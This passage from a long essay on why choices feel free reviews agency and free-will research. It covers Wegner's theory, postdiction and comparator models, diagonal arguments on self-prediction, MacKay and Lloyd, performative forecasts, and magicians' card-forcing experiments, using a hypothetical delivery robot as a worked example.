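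The theory concerns the first strand, the sense that I caused this, and it makes a prediction about timing. The students presumably knew equally little about what caused the stop whether they heard "swan" thirty seconds or one second before it, so a gap in their knowledge can't explain why their ratings differed. But Wegner's third condition does involve a gap, because a person who overlooks a rival cause, like the squirrel, keeps a feeling they would lose if they found that cause.

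### Choices that seem to come before their cause

If people infer that they chose, they may also infer when they chose. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Bear and Bloom (2016) tested whether a later event can influence a choice that already seems complete. Participants saw five white circles and tried to pick one in their heads before one turned red. They then reported whether they had picked the red circle, picked another, or run out of time. A computer selected the red circle at random, so people who had finished choosing before it turned red should have picked it about 20 per cent of the time.

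When the circle turned red very quickly, participants reported having picked it more than 30 per cent of the time. When it took longer, the figure fell to nearly 20 per cent. In Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will*, Bear argues that this drop rules out lying or a general wish to be right, because either would have raised the figure at every delay. In a related experiment, the bias appeared even when people were highly confident about what they had chosen.

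Suppose the red circle determined the answer on some fraction *f* of the trials, and people picked it at the chance rate of 0.2 on the rest. A reported rate of 0.3 then means that 0.2(1 − *f*) + *f* = 0.3, so *f* is 0.125, or one trial in eight. On these assumptions, most of the reported choices did not depend on the red circle, even at the shortest delays.

The results also don't show whether the red circle affects a choice that is still in progress, which the person then dates too early, or the person's memory of a finished choice. Bear acknowledges that the illusion may be limited to quick choices made without much thought. Picking one of five identical circles is that kind of choice, and the distortion lasts about a quarter of a second, so it can't explain why someone feels that she freely chose a career.

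The missing-model account fits part of this result, since the participants did not notice what had influenced them and felt that they had chosen. But it doesn't predict when a choice should seem to have happened. *We Infer Rather Than Perceive the Moment We Decided to Act* reports more direct evidence that people use later events to work out when they decided. In one experiment, participants made a simple movement and heard a beep 5 to 60 milliseconds afterwards, which misled them about when they had moved. The later the beep, the later they said they had decided. In another, they watched their own hand on video delayed by 120 milliseconds, and reported deciding 44 milliseconds later than without the delay.

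### Comparing predicted and actual movement

A different explanation of the sense of agency comes from research on how the brain controls movement. Suppose a man reaches out to switch on a light. According to the comparator model, his brain sends a command to his muscles and uses a copy of the command to predict what he will feel and see. If the prediction matches what happens, he feels that he did it. If the light stays off, or comes on in an unexpected colour, the feeling weakens.

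This fits with how rarely people notice feeling like the author of an action. According to *From action intentions to action effects* (2014), the sense of authorship becomes apparent mainly when something breaks the expected sequence. For example, people rarely think about moving a cursor until it stops following the mouse.

The comparison need not involve conscious thought, so it suits what psychologists call the feeling of agency better than the judgment of agency. According to *How aging shapes our sense of agency* (2024), researchers mainly measure the judgment by asking people, but can measure the feeling only indirectly. One indirect measure uses the fact that a voluntary movement and the sound it causes seem closer together in time than they really are. *The Forward Model* (2021) adds that the comparison can't produce the judgment by itself, because people also draw on context and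 their beliefs. *The dynamic bodily self across lifespan* (2026) outlines a theory called cue integration, which accordingly combines signals from the body with the sort of outside evidence that Wegner emphasised.

Recent experiments have tested whether the brain compares results with a prediction or simply with a goal. Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, separated the two by sometimes giving people false feedback on their accuracy. In each of two experiments, sixteen participants moved a pen across a tablet towards a target on a screen. A cloak hid their arms, and the cursor was invisible as they moved. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false when the pen had landed in or near the target. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour, from 0 to 100.

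If a person's brain predicts a miss from the movement, a target that turns green should violate the prediction and lower the person's rating of how responsible they felt. A target that turns red after a miss should leave the rating high. Instead, people felt responsible when the target turned green, even if they had missed it, and less responsible when it turned red. The data favoured the goal explanation over the prediction explanation by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰ in both experiments.

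That figure compares only two explanations, and Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge a third that their data can't exclude. Participants may have felt more control over green outcomes because people like to take credit for successes, and green always meant success. The participants also never reported whether they had noticed their errors. In the main analysis of the second experiment, the estimated effect of a match between colour and movement rose from 0.62 for the closest misses to 6.85 for the widest, though a match with the goal had an effect of about 19 in both cases. Predictions from movement may therefore matter when the error is large enough to feel, although in a further analysis the distance of a miss added nothing to the effect of the colour.

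The sense of agency may not require goals either. RIKEN's *Model helps explain how our sense of agency arises* (2019) describes simulations suggesting that reliable signals arriving at the predicted time could be enough to produce it, even without intention. *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2026) notes evidence that the comparison model applies to control of the body, but says that researchers dispute whether it extends to effects outside the body.

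Either version explains only the first strand, since the man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint also meets his immediate goal and feels his arm move as predicted. Both versions also predict that false feedback about a result can weaken a person's sense of agency without affecting her knowledge of why she chose. The missing-model account gives no reason to expect this.

### An inner source of surprise

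Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with the aim of making brain-like AI safe, comes closest to explaining how the missing model could become part of what the self-model contains. He starts with the idea that brains constantly learn to predict what will happen next. A rock soon stops surprising the person who handles it. The static on an old television stays unpredictable, but nobody needs to predict it. A live mouse keeps doing things that are unpredictable and worth watching. Byrnes thinks people come to treat this surprisingness as a property of the mouse itself, much as they treat funniness as a property of a joke.

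Children also learn to see some unpredictable things as wanting something. A person watching someone drink coffee can't predict the exact path of the hand, but expects the cup to reach the mouth. Byrnes suggests that small children then find the same pattern in their own minds. They can't predict their next thought, yet their thoughts tend towards certain results, such as getting a biscuit. So they picture something inside them that wants the biscuit and decides how to get it, which Byrnes calls the Active Self.

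This differs from merely lacking an explanation. Someone looking at a complicated clock may have no idea what it will do next, but she blames her own ignorance and assumes that the gears determine it. But in her picture of herself, the Active Self is unpredictable by nature. She finds it hard even to imagine that a mechanism determines her decisions, because that would contradict what she takes the Active Self to be. Nichols has to explain how a person gets from seeing no cause to believing that there is none, whereas on Byrnes's account that belief is already part of her picture of herself.

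The account covers two parts of the feeling, that I caused this and that nothing settled it beforehand. It also helps with two cases that are awkward for the missing-model account. If a man tries not to scratch an itch but does, he will blame an urge, because his planning was aimed at not scratching and the Active Self is whatever he thinks his planning serves. The same may be true of the sudden craving for herring if he would rather not have it. Hume's honest friend can regard his honesty as his own will even though it is perfectly predictable, because wanting something partly means having a predictable aim.

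Byrnes predicts that if the Active Self is something people learn to picture, some of them will picture it differently or not at all. He points to meditators who say that their sense of an inner decider has disappeared, and to traditions that place the self in the chest or the belly instead of the head. This variation would be hard to predict from the missing-model account. The meditators presumably still can't see what causes their choices, so on that account one would expect the feeling to remain. But the evidence is mostly self-report. Byrnes has not tested his story about small children, and it is harder to test than the effect of playing a word through someone's headphones.

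### Combining the two explanations

The delivery robot from earlier shows how a gap in the self-model and a list of options can work together. In the last version, the robot's self-model gave routes A and B equal scores and left out its habit of repeating the last route, which made it take A. We can now separately vary whether the self-model includes the habit and whether it lists both routes as available. The robot takes A in every case, but its explanation changes.

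| | Habit missing from the self-model | Habit included in the self-model |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes listed | "I could have taken B, and nothing settled it." | "I could have taken B, but my habit favoured A." |
| Only route A listed | "A was the only route." | "A was the only route, and my habit favours it too." |

The list leads the robot to conclude "I could have taken B". If its self-model treats the known factors as complete, the gap also lets it conclude that nothing determined its choice. But the robot can't learn from either one that it was the one that moved. For that it needs something like Wegner's inference or a comparison between the movement it expected and the one that occurred. So the two families of explanation can both be right about humans, each explaining a different part of the feeling.

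The missing-model account and the comparison model need not conflict, because they concern predictions about different things. On the missing-model account, a choice feels free partly because the person can't see what made it inevitable. On the comparison model, an action feels like hers because its results match what she predicted. A woman may be unable to say whether she will order the soup or the salad, and still know exactly how her voice will sound when she orders. If she heard herself ask for chips instead, the order would feel less like her own.

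The accounts mainly disagree about the top right-hand cell of the table, where the agent knows both its options and the cause of its choice. Spinoza's account implies that a person in this position would experience her decision the way she experiences going up in a lift. McCarthy's implies that she could still sincerely say "I can, but I won't". Yudkowsky is in between, because he requires her to be uncertain while she is deciding but allows her to know the causes afterwards.

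Ordinary experience gives McCarthy some support. A woman may learn and accept that she ordered the soup only because the room was cold, yet still feel that she could have had the salad. It was on the menu, she had the money, and she knew how to order it. Learning about the cold fills a gap in her self-model without removing the salad from her list of options. But she may well stop thinking that nothing settled her choice. If she does, that part of the feeling depended on the gap.

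## Can an agent predict its own choice before making it?

On Yudkowsky's account, a choice feels open partly because the chooser doesn't yet know what she will choose. She may not have finished thinking, or there may be a reason no agent could know its own choice in advance. Several writers have argued for the second possibility with proofs from logic and computer science, and some think these proofs explain why people feel free. The proofs are sound, but they show less than people often think. An agent can't correctly predict a choice to someone who will hear the prediction and do the opposite, but it can contain a complete description of itself and often work out correctly what it is going to do.

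### A machine that contains its own description

Minsky gave two reasons why a self-model isn't paradoxical, even though a complete one would have to include a model of itself, then a model of that model, and so on without end. First, the inner model can be simplified, with nothing in the place where its own self-model would go. Second, even a complete self-model is possible, because one can build a Turing machine (Alan Turing's idealised computer, with unlimited memory) that prints a full description of itself and also carries out any other computation.

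The trick is to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys the instruction will write out the whole instruction. The instruction contains a quotation of only its first half, so it doesn't need a quotation inside the quotation. A program can write out its own code in the same way, using a stored text once as instructions and once as data.

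A program that has its own description can also run that description. Minsky pointed out that the program could then calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation. For example, the delivery robot could work out on Monday night which route it would take on Tuesday if route B became safer.

Minsky did see one limit, which is that no machine or mind can analyse exactly what it is doing at each step while doing it. The analysis would add steps that also needed analysing, so the machine or mind would never get past the first step. But he saw no logical obstacle to a machine understanding its own basic principles or examining every detail of a state it had recorded earlier.

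### An agent that does the opposite

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, give a short proof that no program can predict every agent. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a program P can predict any agent. Given descriptions of the agent and its situation, P always finishes, and correctly outputs the agent's choice, 0 or 1.
2. Build a program R that takes an agent's description, uses P to predict what that agent would choose if given its own description, and outputs the opposite.
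3. Give R its own description. If P predicts 0, R outputs 1, and if P predicts 1, R outputs 0.
4. P is wrong either way, so there is no such program as P.

This is called a diagonal argument, and a table below shows why. P fails even though it has R's entire program and R is fully deterministic. Suppose we build R around a real predictor that times out after an hour and outputs 0. R will then output 1, and anyone watching can foresee this. The predictor might even compute the right answer, but it can't put that answer where R will read it.

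Nayakar and Srikanth also argue that libertarian free will, if it exists, must involve something uncomputable and in that sense beyond physics. The proof doesn't support this. R is an ordinary program that adds one reversal to whatever predictor it contains. No predictor can be right about all such programs, but this doesn't require any single agent to do anything uncomputable.

### MacKay on porridge and prunes

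The British physicist Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to people in a 1960 paper on free choice in the journal *Mind*. In *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk that summarises the argument, MacKay (1960) imagines a super-scientist who can read every detail of a man's brain and calculate what it will do next. The scientist shows the man a written description of his brain. If the description concerns his breathing, reading it may make him breathe faster, but the scientist can allow for this and write a description that will be right once the man has read it.

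MacKay thought a scientist could not give a man a description of his own brain that he would be right to believe, if it covered the part that takes the description in. The description may be correct as long as the scientist keeps it to himself, but believing it would change the man's brain and make the description out of date. To be correct after he read it, it would have to describe a state that his brain reaches only by reading it. MacKay therefore called the description "logically indeterminate" for the man, even if his brain is deterministic.

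MacKay's *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?* applies this to a choice between porridge and prunes. If someone hands you a prediction that you will choose porridge, you can treat it as a fresh opportunity to make up your mind. If the predictor tries to allow for your reaction, he must also allow for the effect of that adjustment, and so on. But a sneeze that has gone far enough will happen whatever anyone tells you. MacKay thought that this difference separates voluntary from involuntary actions, and that the freedom we feel in choosing is our power to defy anyone who predicts the choice to us. This offers another reason why digestion doesn't feel free, since we can't defy a prediction that we will digest our lunch.

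The philosopher John Thorp objected that a computer could give a man predictions already adjusted for his reaction, which he could believe without making them false. *Grice's "Indeterminacy"* (JLS, 2011) reproduces C. Tinker's defence of MacKay against this objection, which is that an adjusted prediction is correct only if the man believes it, so he makes no mistake in rejecting it. William Hasker answered that if the predictor knows the man will believe the prediction, the mere logical possibility that he won't gives him no power over the outcome. MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what a man is psychologically able to reject with what he is rationally obliged to accept.

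MacKay's reply works for a complete description of the man's brain, since believing the description would change the brain. It works less well for a prediction of what he will have for breakfast. If he detests prunes, the prediction "you will choose porridge" is correct whether or not he believes it, because he has no wish to defy it, though he may have the power to.

### Lloyd's deciders

In *A Turing test for free will*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) uses the theory of computation to argue for a broader limit. He treats an agent as a "decider", a program that answers a question yes or no, or never answers. Turing had proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. Lloyd extends this to show that no general method can determine, for every decider, whether it will reach a decision and what that decision will be. Any such method must fail for some decisions,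 and there is no way to determine in advance which ones. A method that is allowed to make mistakes can fail less often, but it will still fail sometimes.

Real agents don't have unlimited time, so Lloyd also considers deciders with a deadline, where not answering in time counts as no. For example, a dog that hasn't decided to flee by the deadline must fight. Anyone can find such a decider's answer by simulating it until the deadline, but no general method can always find the answer within the time the deciders themselves are allowed. The following table, with made-up answers, shows why.

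| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decider 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decider 3 | no | yes | **yes** |

If the table continues forever and lists every decider that meets the deadline, reversing the answers on the diagonal gives the series no, yes, no, and so on. This series differs from decider 1's answers on question 1, from decider 2's on question 2, and so on down the table. No decider in the table gives this series, so none can produce it by the deadline. But if a method could predict every decider in time, a decider could easily produce the series by predicting each answer on the diagonal and reversing it. So no such method exists. Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than being yourself.

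The proof shows that a method that works for every decider must sometimes take longer than the decider does. Lloyd sometimes makes the stronger claim that anyone who wants to know a decision in advance must put in at least as much effort as the decider. His own lunches are a counterexample to that stronger claim. For years he went to the same restaurant in Santa Fe, studied the menu at length, felt that anything was possible, and ordered the chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order, presumably from remembering his previous lunches rather than simulating his brain, and he could have used the same evidence.

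### Forecasts that remain true after publication

Economists had a similar debate about public forecasts. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible, because people would react to a published forecast and change the outcome. In 1954 Herbert Simon (writing about elections) and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (writing about prices) replied that a forecaster can in principle find a forecast that comes true even though people react to it.

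Suppose a candidate will get 60 per cent of the vote if nobody publishes a forecast. If a forecast puts her above 50 per cent, some of her supporters stay at home, and she loses a quarter of a point for every point the forecast is above 50. For a published forecast *p* above 50, her share is 60 − 0.25(*p* − 50). A forecast of 60 gives her 57.5, and a forecast of 57.5 gives her about 58.1, so both are wrong. A forecast of 58 is correct, because she then loses two points and gets exactly 58.

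So MacKay's regress of allowances doesn't have to be endless. In this example, the forecasts go 60, 57.5, 58.1, 58.0 and settle. If she lost one and a half points for every point above 50, they would go 60, 45, 67.5 and swing more and more widely, but a forecast of 54 would still be correct. The forecaster can find it by solving an equation, without making the allowances one at a time.

In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the general argument with a drawing. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the result runs up the side, so correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. A line drawn from the left edge to the right without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal somewhere. A correct forecast therefore exists whenever the result changes continuously with the forecast.

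Voters may not actually react this way. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects that the burden of Simon's proof isn't really mathematical, and the theorem indeed gives no reason to think that voters' reactions are continuous. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, adds that the forecaster would have to know how people will react, including how far they will believe him, so he may never find the correct forecast even if there is one.

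A single choice between soup and salad has no intermediate results, so any effect a forecast has on the order must be a sudden switch. Suppose a contrary customer orders soup whenever the announced chance of soup is below 50 per cent, and salad otherwise. Every announced chance is then wrong. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can still match the outcomes on average, even without continuity, by choosing the forecast partly at random. The forecaster might announce 49 per cent on a random half of the days and 51 per cent on the rest. The customer would then order soup on half of the days. That matches the average forecast but doesn't help predict what she will order today. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

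The delivery robot can make its own forecast before it sets out. In the original example, its real scores were 7.5 for route A and 7.0 for route B. Suppose predicting a route now changes that route's score.

| Effect on the predicted route's score | If it predicts A | If it predicts B | Correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A 7.5, B 7.0: takes A | A 7.5, B 7.0: takes A | A |
| Minus 0.3 | A 7.2, B 7.0: takes A | A 7.5, B 6.7: takes A | A |
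| Minus 1 | A 6.5, B 7.0: takes B | A 7.5, B 6.0: takes A | Neither |
| Plus 1 | A 8.5, B 7.0: takes A | A 7.5, B 8.0: takes B | Either |

The robot can't predict itself correctly in the third row, where it defies its own predictions. In the second row, it mildly dislikes doing what it predicted, but not enough to cancel A's lead, so it can still know that it will take A. In the last row, it tends to do what it predicts, and either prediction would come true. Groups of people can behave this way too, as in Palacio-Vera's example of a bank run, where people act as they expect others to act.

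One could object that the robot in the first row made its choice early rather than predicting it, since it found the answer by comparing the scores. Some decision theorists have said something similar about people.

### Can you give odds on your own choice?

The philosopher Isaac Levi held that "deliberation crowds out prediction". He thought a woman deciding between soup and salad can assign a probability to the soup being cold, but not to her ordering it. Wolfgang Spohn had argued in 1977 that an adequate decision model must not contain probabilities for the agent's own options.

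One of their arguments depends on a common way of measuring belief. If someone will pay at most £3 for a ticket worth £5 if it rains, she believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain. Suppose we measure the woman's belief about what she will order for lunch this way. The soup is worth £10 to her and the salad £9, so without a bet she will order the soup.

Now someone offers her a ticket that pays £5 if she orders the salad. If she buys it and orders the salad, she gets £14 of value minus the ticket's price. If she refuses it and orders the soup, she gets £10. So she should buy the ticket at any price below £4, which suggests that her degree of belief that she will order the salad is 0.8. By the same reasoning, a ticket that pays £5 if she orders the soup is worth buying at any price below £5, which suggests a degree of belief of 1. The two figures add up to 1.8, but the probabilities of mutually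 exclusive options can't add up to more than 1. If the prize for ordering the salad rises to £20, the first figure becomes 0.95. The figures depend on the size of the prize and how much she likes each dish, so they don't measure what she expects to do.

James Joyce, the decision theorist, replied in 2002 that the argument relies on a flawed view of how to measure belief. This seems right. A runner who accepts a bet on her own race may run harder because of it, so the bet is a poor measure of how likely she thought she was to win. But that doesn't mean she had no opinion about her chances. Wlodek Rabinowicz, also in 2002, concluded that an agent can predict a choice while still deliberating about it. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) defends the same conclusion.

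Levi and Spohn also argued that such probabilities would be useless. The woman compares the soup with the salad by considering how good each is likely to be if she orders it, and she doesn't need to know how likely she is to order it. That is true, but people can have beliefs they don't need for the decision they are making. If she has ordered soup on nine of the last ten Fridays, she can know this and think she will probably order it again. That prediction may even be useful to a friend who was hoping to share a salad.

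Levi also argued from rational choice. Suppose the woman is certain she will choose rationally and has worked out that the soup is better. She can then be certain she won't order the salad. Levi thought an option must be a serious possibility for the person choosing, so the salad would no longer be an option, and "the soup is the best of my options" would be trivial. One possible reply, based on McCarthy's "I can, but I won't," is that the salad can remain an option because she would get it if she ordered it, even though she knows she won't.

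Levi may still be right about certainty. If the woman is already sure she will order the soup, she may have nothing left to deliberate about. But she can be 90 per cent sure while she reads the menu.

### Velleman's epistemic freedom

In a 1989 paper, the philosopher David Velleman argued that people deciding what to do have an unusual freedom in what they may believe, which he called "epistemic freedom". Someone who wonders whether it will rain should follow the evidence, because her belief won't affect the weather. But if she is deciding what to order and concludes "I'll have the soup", that belief may lead her to order it, and "I'll have the salad" might equally have led her to order the salad. She can adopt either belief without being wrong, although they can't both be true.

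Velleman held that an intention is a kind of belief about what one will do that helps make itself true. It can do this, he thought, because people want to know what they are doing, which gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. Joyce drew on this idea to explain how someone can have beliefs about her own decisions while she is still making them.

Velleman argued that people mistake this freedom for a different one. A woman correctly senses that the evidence doesn't oblige her to believe she will have the soup, and she concludes that nothing in the world has settled what she will have. That doesn't follow, because in the last row of the robot's table either prediction would come true, but the robot's program may still determine which one it makes.

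This explains the third strand of felt freedom, the sense that nothing settled the choice beforehand, without relying on ignorance of its causes. It works best for close choices. Route B is behind by 0.5, so a prediction of B can come true only if it adds more than 0.5 to B's score. Similarly, a heavy smoker who announces that he will stop tomorrow may find that the announcement isn't enough. Hume's honest friend is a harder case. If he came to believe that he would stab Hume for the silver inkstand, he would presumably be wrong, yet he may feel free in leaving Hume alone. Velleman could answer that the friend would have stabbed Hume if he had really intended to, but that he never forms that intention.

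### What the limits imply for felt freedom

MacKay and Lloyd both connect felt freedom with unpredictability, but people can be unable to predict a result without feeling free about it. A child dividing 4,823 by 7 may be unable to know the answer until she works it out, but she doesn't feel free to make it anything other than 689. People can also feel free about a choice they can predict. A man who has had porridge every morning for ten years may know that he will have it today and still feel that he could have prunes instead.

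MacKay's version handles the sum better, because learning the answer gives the child no power to change it. But even a very simple device can pass his test for a voluntary action. Suppose a lamp turns on when someone types "off" and turns off when someone types "on". No prediction typed into the lamp can be correct, yet there is no reason to think the lamp feels anything. Lloyd accepts that a decider need not be conscious, and his proofs apply to any program that answers questions, including a phone's operating system.

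The limits also apply only before the choice. Once R has produced its output, anyone with a record of the run can explain it completely by saying that the predictor output 0 and R reversed it. Minsky's machine can do this for itself by examining a state it recorded earlier, and Lloyd's deciders could keep such records too. These proofs therefore can't explain the ignorance of causes that Spinoza described. A man may still not know years later why he proposed in March, even though it was logically possible for him to find out.

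## Do people feel free when the cause of a choice is hidden from them?

It is hard to test in ordinary life whether people feel free because they don't know what caused their choices, since usually nobody else knows either. An experimenter can get around this by supplying a cause and hiding it. If the missing-model account is right, people should feel free as long as they don't notice the cause, and less free once they do. Magicians have hidden causes in this way for centuries, and psychologists have borrowed their methods.

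### How a magician forces a card

Magicians call it "forcing" when they control a spectator's choice, or its result, while she believes she chose freely. Some forces control only the result. *Would you be impressed*, an article on magic and chatbots, describes a magician who asks which colour is "safe", red or black. If the spectator says red, he keeps the red cards, because they are safe from being thrown away. If she says black, he throws the black cards away, because they are safe from being picked. Her answer may be as free as any other, and the trick hides only that it makes no difference. Other forces change what the spectator picks. According to *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation*, a magician may draw a three in the air and make a diamond shape with his hands to prompt the spectator to choose a particular card. The missing-model account concerns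 hidden causes of a choice, so only a force that changes the choice can test it.

Shalom, de Sousa Serro and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing in Freedom or Forced to Choose?*, had a professional magician perform for 31 people in a shopping mall. In the first trick, he flicked through a deck in front of the spectator, timing it to favour one card, and asked her to pick one in her mind. In the second, he held out the deck and timed his hands so that the card he wanted reached her fingers just as she took one. He then asked her to name any card, and finally to think of a number. If she didn't choose the card he had tried to make her choose, he produced her card anyway by sleight of hand, so she couldn't tell from the trick whether he had influenced her choice.

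After each trick, the spectators rated how free their choice had felt, from 0 (free) to 1 (forced). The first force worked on 14 of the 31 people and the second on 17. The average rating was 0.14 when a force had worked and 0.11 when it had failed, a difference that could easily be chance. The magician had not tried to influence their choice of number, and its average rating of 0.05 was not reliably different either.

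With so few people, a true difference of 0.1 between forced and unforced choices would also fit these figures. Even when a force failed, something caused the spectator's choice, and she presumably didn't know what it was. Both groups of choices therefore had hidden causes. The missing-model account correctly predicts that they should feel alike, but so does any theory in which felt freedom has nothing to do with causes. The equal ratings suggest that an unnoticed influence doesn't take away the feeling of freedom, but they don't show that ignorance of the cause produces it.

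### When the influence becomes noticeable

A better test makes the influence gradually easier to notice. Shalom and colleagues filmed the magician flicking through decks 103 times, with one card slightly bent so it stayed in view longer, and showed the films to 20 people in a laboratory. About 49 cards were visible in each film, so someone choosing at random would pick any given card about 2 per cent of the time. People picked the card that was visible longest on 20.8 per cent of trials, and the last card in the deck on 15.0 per cent. Their ratings depended on how long the card they picked had been visible.

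| Time in view | Effect on choice | Effect on felt freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Under 120 milliseconds | None | None |
| 120 to 200 milliseconds | Chance of being picked rises almost tenfold, to about 10 per cent | None |
| Over 200 milliseconds | Chance of being picked rises further | People report feeling forced |

Extra time in view influenced people's choices at both 150 and 250 milliseconds, but they felt the influence only at 250. The missing-model account predicts this pattern, which we would not expect if felt freedom had nothing to do with causes.

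Over all the trials, however, people did rate forced choices as slightly more forced than unforced ones. Shalom and colleagues measured how well each person's ratings separated the two. In effect, their measure is how often the person rated a randomly picked forced choice as more forced than a randomly picked unforced one. Guessing would give 0.5, and the averages were 0.61 for cards at the end of the deck and 0.62 for cards with long exposures. Five of the 20 people were close to guessing on both, while seven did fairly well on both.

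An eye-tracker did pick up the influence. Between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds after the chosen card appeared, people's pupils differed in size depending on whether that card had a long exposure, whatever they later said about feeling forced. Like Hume's spectator, an experimenter reading the tracker had evidence about the cause that the chooser didn't have.

The threshold may instead reflect the strength of the influence, since a card that stays in view longer is easier to notice but also has a stronger effect on the choice. *Influencing choice without awareness* (Olson, Amlani and colleagues, 2015) makes this less likely. One of the researchers, a professional magician, stopped people on campuses and streets in Vancouver and flicked through a deck in about half a second, keeping one card in view long enough that it was probably the only one they could see clearly. Of 105 people, 103 (98 per cent)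 picked it. That is about as strong as an influence can get, yet only about 9 per cent of those who picked the card said they hadn't felt free.

The magician asked 61 of them why they had picked that card. About half gave no reason. Ten confabulated, and eight of these said the card had a bright colour, an explanation that people gave even when the card was black. But 11 said they had clearly seen only one card, and another eight said their card "stood out". These 19 explanations were more or less accurate. Only ten people in the whole study denied feeling free, so at least nine of the 19 must have felt free while knowing roughly why they had picked the card, though they probably didn't realise that the magician had arranged it.

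His question may have encouraged this. He asked whether they had felt free to choose any card or had felt that he influenced them. Someone who thought "I took the only card I could see" could truthfully say she had noticed no influence from him. Several people also said afterwards that they had felt nervous or under pressure, and may have given the answer they thought he wanted. But the results were much the same when a research assistant asked the questions.

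The effect was weaker on a computer. Olson and colleagues showed 43 students 28 rapid series of 26 cards, with one card in each series visible for 150 milliseconds and the others for 20 to 70. The students picked that card 30 per cent of the time, against about 4 per cent by chance. Afterwards 66 per cent said they had felt free. When the experimenters told them about the longer card, 60 per cent said they had noticed it, so at least a quarter reported both feeling free and noticing the card. Some may have said they noticed it only because they had just been told about it, but about a quarter of those who said so also said they had deliberately picked the card shown for longest.

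### Reaching for the third card

Both studies asked people about a magician who was trying to manipulate them. *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions* (Pailhès and Kuhn, 2020) tested a more ordinary influence, how far a person has to reach. In two experiments, each with 100 people, an experimenter sat at a cafeteria table with four cards face down in a row and asked the person opposite to push one towards her. The third card from the person's left is the easiest to reach with the right hand. Overall, 52 per cent pushed that card, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance, and they felt as free as the people who pushed one of the others.

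If position decided the choice for some people and the rest chose at random, the first group would be 36 per cent of the total, by the same calculation used earlier for the red circle. About three in ten of the people who pushed the third card would then have pushed it by chance, which makes any difference in felt freedom harder to detect.

In the first experiment, Pailhès and Kuhn also asked people to guess how many others would take the same card. Those who had taken the third card guessed 40 per cent on average, but the true figure was 55. Those who had taken one of the other cards guessed 38 per cent, but on average only 15 per cent of people took each of those. Since the guesses were so similar, neither people's self-models nor their models of others seem to have included the effect of a card's position.

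A small change of wording weakened the force. In the second experiment, 60 per cent of people took the third card when the experimenter asked them to push a card towards her, but only 36 per cent did when she asked them to choose a card and then push it. People also felt freer when she asked them to choose, although the wording had made no difference to how free they felt in the first experiment. If the effect is real, the missing-model account doesn't explain it, because people presumably knew equally little about why they took their card under both wordings. The view that felt freedom comes from a list of options explains it better, since the word "choose" draws attention to the other three cards.

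### Do people expect to see what causes their decisions?

Nichols's argument requires a spectator to assume that she would have detected a force if there had been one. Otherwise, she might notice no force and still suspect that there was one. In five surveys, four of them with students at the University of Arizona, Kozuch and Nichols tested whether people make this assumption.

In the first, 32 students read about people such as John, who is deciding to go outside and paying close attention to his thoughts and feelings. On a scale from 1 to 7, they were undecided about whether John could really fail to know *that* he was deciding (average 3.9), but they tended to agree that he could fail to know *why* (average 5.2). So they did not believe that people always know the causes of their decisions.

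The other four surveys compared decisions with things that people might find harder to explain. The figures are average agreement that the person would be aware of the cause, except in the last row, which gives the percentage who said they'd know in advance that they would move.

| Respondents | Higher expectation of awareness | Lower expectation of awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 99 students | What leads me to a decision: 5.47 out of 7 | What leads me to an urge: 4.69 out of 7 |
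| 45 students | A belief about a pill, which led people to accept stronger shocks: 5.23 out of 7 | A memorised word pair, which led people to name a brand: 3.19 out of 7 |
| 98 people online | A webcam, which made people more generous: 3.91 out of 6 | A drawing of an eye, which made people more generous: 2.71 out of 6 |
| 65 students | Deciding to flex the wrist: 68 per cent | Recoiling from a picture of a spider: 19 per cent |

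The pill and the word pair come from real experiments. In one, people accepted far stronger electric shocks after experimenters gave them a dummy pill and said it caused palpitations, because they blamed the pill for the effects of the shocks. In the other, people who had memorised the pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The students in the survey expected people to be aware of how the pill had affected them, but only 3 of 12 people interviewed after the experiment said they had blamed it for their symptoms.

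The last row is based on Benjamin Libet's study of when people become aware of deciding to move. Respondents read that the brain area responsible for a movement becomes active half a second before the movement, and said whether they would already know by then that they were going to move. Kozuch and Nichols excluded 23 of the original 88 students because they had clearly misunderstood the description. Among the 32 who had explained their answers clearly, the gap widened to 79 per cent against none. In the pill and word-pair survey, half of the original 90 students failed a comprehension check, so the results come from the unusually attentive half who passed.

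These surveys support a weaker premise than the argument needs. The students agreed that they could *usually* see what leads them to a decision, which allows for exceptions. Seeing what led to a decision is also different from seeing everything that settled it. A woman can be sure that the cold led her to order soup without ruling out other causes. The surveys also didn't measure how free a decision felt, so they can't show whether people who expect to see more of the causes feel freer when they see none.

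A webcam gives a player in a money-sharing game a reason to be generous, since someone may be watching, but a drawing of an eye doesn't. Kozuch and Nichols conclude that people expect to be aware of influences that look like reasons, and decisions seem to consist of such influences. Seeing a card for an extra tenth of a second, however, is no reason to pick it, and neither is not having to reach as far for it. The spectators still felt free, but by their own standards they shouldn't expect to notice influences like these, so failing to notice any gives them no reason to think there were none.

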